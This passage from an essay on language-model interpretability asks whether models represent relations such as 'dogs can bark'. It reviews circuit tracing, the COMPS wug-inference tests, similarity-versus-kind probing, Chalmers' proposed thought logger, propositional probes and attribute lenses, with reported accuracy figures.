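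One of their prompts asked for the opposite of "small". The traced circuit contained features for smallness and separate features for the antonym relation, which together activated features for largeness. When the researchers suppressed the antonym features and activated features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym of "small". When they replaced the smallness features with features for hotness but left the antonym features alone, it answered "cold". They could therefore change the relation and the concept independently. The circuit worked much the same way in English, French and Chinese.

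This is the kind of evidence needed to support the propositional claim for ANTONYM. The corresponding test for dogs, swapping CAN for FEARS, might be harder because the method takes the model's pattern of attention as given, and in Geva and colleagues' account the relation selects the attribute through attention. The Anthropic researchers also reported that their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

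### When a novel animal is a dog

Someone who knows that dogs can bark should be able to infer that a dog with an unfamiliar name can bark too. In *COMPS*, Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) tested 22 language models with sentences such as "A wug is a dog. Therefore, a wug can bark." They compared the probability of "can bark" in this example with its probability when "cat" replaced "dog".

The first test measured how well the models matched properties to familiar things. The models usually assigned a property to the right concept when the alternative was very different, for example breathing to a bear rather than a bottle. They did much worse when the two concepts were similar, for example in assigning "is a mammal" to a walrus rather than a shark. The best model, GPT-J, picked the right concept over all four alternatives for only 53 per cent of the items, compared with 6.25 per cent for guessing.

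| Type of sentence | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Familiar animals only | 67.1% |
| A wug is a dog | 68.9% |
| The same, with a sentence about another animal before it | 59.2% |
| The same, with a sentence about another animal after it | 47.2% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent throughout. The models did slightly better with wugs than with familiar animals, but inheritance can't explain all of their correct answers about wugs. When they got a sentence about a familiar animal wrong, they still got the matching wug sentence right 41.3 per cent of the time, and a model can't pass on a property that it doesn't attribute to dogs.

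A model can solve the simple wug sentences by word association, because only one version contains the word "dog". The distracting sentences remove this cue. After "A wug is a dog. A dax is a cat", the model has to assign a higher probability to "a wug can bark" than to "a dax can bark". Both versions mention a dog and a cat, so the model has to match each novel word to its animal.

Judging by their errors, many of the models instead preferred the most recent novel word. In this order, "dax" is the closer of the two novel words to the conclusion, and GPT-J's accuracy was as low as 23.8 per cent on items where it got the underlying property right. A model that made no use of the sentences about dogs and cats would score about 50 per cent, so GPT-J must have systematically preferred "dax". The larger models of this type were the most affected, and even GPT-3 fell below chance on a smaller version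 of the test.

All of these models are old, and the test gave them no examples. *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models* (2024) reports that examples and instructions clearly improved performance on COMPS, but not consistently. However, if the property belongs to the first novel word in every example, a model can answer correctly by copying that pattern, without knowing anything about dogs.

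### Inheritance and similarity

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, asked models about invented properties of familiar animals, such as whether corgis are daxable given that dogs are. No text describes daxable corgis, so a model has to rely on how corgis relate to dogs.

A language model could apply a property of dogs to corgis either by representing that a corgi is a kind of dog or by extending the property to anything sufficiently similar to a dog. The two methods usually give the same answer, but not always. For example, on a measure of similarity based on human judgments, bees are closer to the category of birds (0.92) than penguins are (0.82).

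Rodriguez and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. The models answered correctly for 79 to 90 per cent of the pairs, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. They were also more likely to extend a property to similar things. When the property in the question differed from the one in the premise, as in "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis have feps?", the models answered "no" in 83 to 98 per cent of cases. Their inferences therefore depended on the property as well as the two categories.

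To find out what produced these answers, the researchers looked for the part of the activation vector that encoded the judgment "B is a kind of A". They learned a rotation of a layer's activations that would concentrate this judgment, if the model represents it, in a few dimensions. They could then copy only the values in those dimensions from one question to another. For example, they might take a question about whether orchids share a property with birds and insert the values from the same question about robins. If those dimensions encode the judgment, the answer should change from "no" to "yes".

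In the best locations, 80 to 85 per cent of such interventions had the predicted effect, about the same as the models' own accuracy. They worked best in the middle layers, around the last token of the second category. The researchers also trained the method to produce two arbitrary words instead of "yes" and "no". This worked less well, so the method wasn't simply teaching the model the task.

They then repeated the test using only pairs for which kind and similarity conflict, such as bird and penguin, which are related by kind but not very similar, or bird and bee, which are similar but not related by kind. The success rate dropped to 63–67 per cent. With a measure of similarity based on word use, the drop was smaller, from 86–90 per cent to 81–85 per cent. The dimensions that represent "is a kind of" therefore also represent similarity, and the researchers call the two entangled.

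This is the clearest causal evidence here that a relation between categories affects a model's inferences, but it doesn't show that the model follows a strict rule such as "whatever is true of dogs is true of corgis". People don't apply such a rule consistently either. In earlier experiments, they were less willing to extend a property from birds to penguins than from birds to robins, even when they agreed that both are birds. So the influence of similarity on a model's inferences doesn't by itself show that the model lacks the relation.

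### Reading propositions from a network

All these experiments start with a particular relation and test whether the model uses it. The philosopher David Chalmers proposes a more general project in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wants researchers to identify a system's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing that dogs can bark or wanting the dog to be quiet. The central challenge he sets is to build a "thought logger", which would take a description of the system's internal workings, and perhaps of its surroundings, and output a running list of these attitudes.

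Each entry would have to be a complete proposition, not just a set of active concepts. More ambitious versions would also record the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanisms that produce it. Chalmers notes that researchers can do this for people only piecemeal, but an AI system's internals are much easier to record than a brain's.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt made a partial attempt in 2024 with propositional probes. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", their method recovers both facts from the model's activations. Probes first detect the names and occupations. The method then pairs them by comparing their vectors in a small subspace where a name and its own occupation are similar. This builds on Feng and Steinhardt's earlier finding that models mark such pairs with matching labels.

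The probes, trained on simple template sentences, also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. The decoded propositions sometimes matched the text when the model's answers didn't, for example when a gender stereotype influenced them. This suggests that a model can represent a fact correctly and fail to use it.

For the question about dogs, the main limitation is that the researchers supply the relations. They choose the possible names, occupations, countries and so on in advance, and the type of value determines the relation, so an occupation means "works as" and a country means "lives in". The probes could pair DOG with BARK, but they would produce the same pair for "the dog can bark" and "the dog fears barking".

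*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) compares a different method with these probes. One of its examples describes a nurse in Singapore and a chief executive in Canada, then adds that the person living in Canada is female. The correct pairing is "female" with the chief executive, contrary to the stereotype. The method finds these pairings in a subspace whose overall structure persists when the text is shuffled. The subspace's location varies between texts, so a thought logger might have to find it again for each one.

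Some earlier probes represented the relation explicitly. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) used stories that describe, for instance, where objects are or what properties they have. It wrote each possible fact as a short sentence, encoded that sentence with a language model, and trained a probe to judge from this encoding and the model's activations for the story whether the fact was true. Two sentences with the same objects but different relations would have different encodings, so this method could in principle distinguish "can bark" from "fears barking". But it can only check propositions a researcher has thought of, and the probe has to learn part of the task itself.

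A model may also lack a complete set of propositions for a probe to find. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts in which objects move between boxes, and found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the activations at the end of the text didn't consistently record the contents of every box. The model may instead work out a box's contents when a question mentions that box. Similarly, a model that has learned that dogs can bark needn't represent this whenever it processes the word "dog". A thought logger would therefore have to distinguish what the model currently represents from what it could work out.

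These probes also concern facts that the text has just stated, but a model's knowledge of dogs is mostly in its weights. Hernandez and colleagues used their linear maps to reveal some of that knowledge. They applied the map for a relation to the activations at the subject and converted the result into words, a technique they call an attribute lens. In one test, they gave GPT-J prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo. The true answer was the model's top prediction for only 2 per cent of nearly 12,000 prompts, but the lens ranked it first for 54 per cent.

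A lens for abilities, applied to the word "dog", should show "bark", and a lens for fears should show something else. Such a difference would be better evidence that the model represents the relation than finding BARK in the DOG vector. But a researcher has to choose the relation in advance, and the lens works only for relations that have a good linear map.
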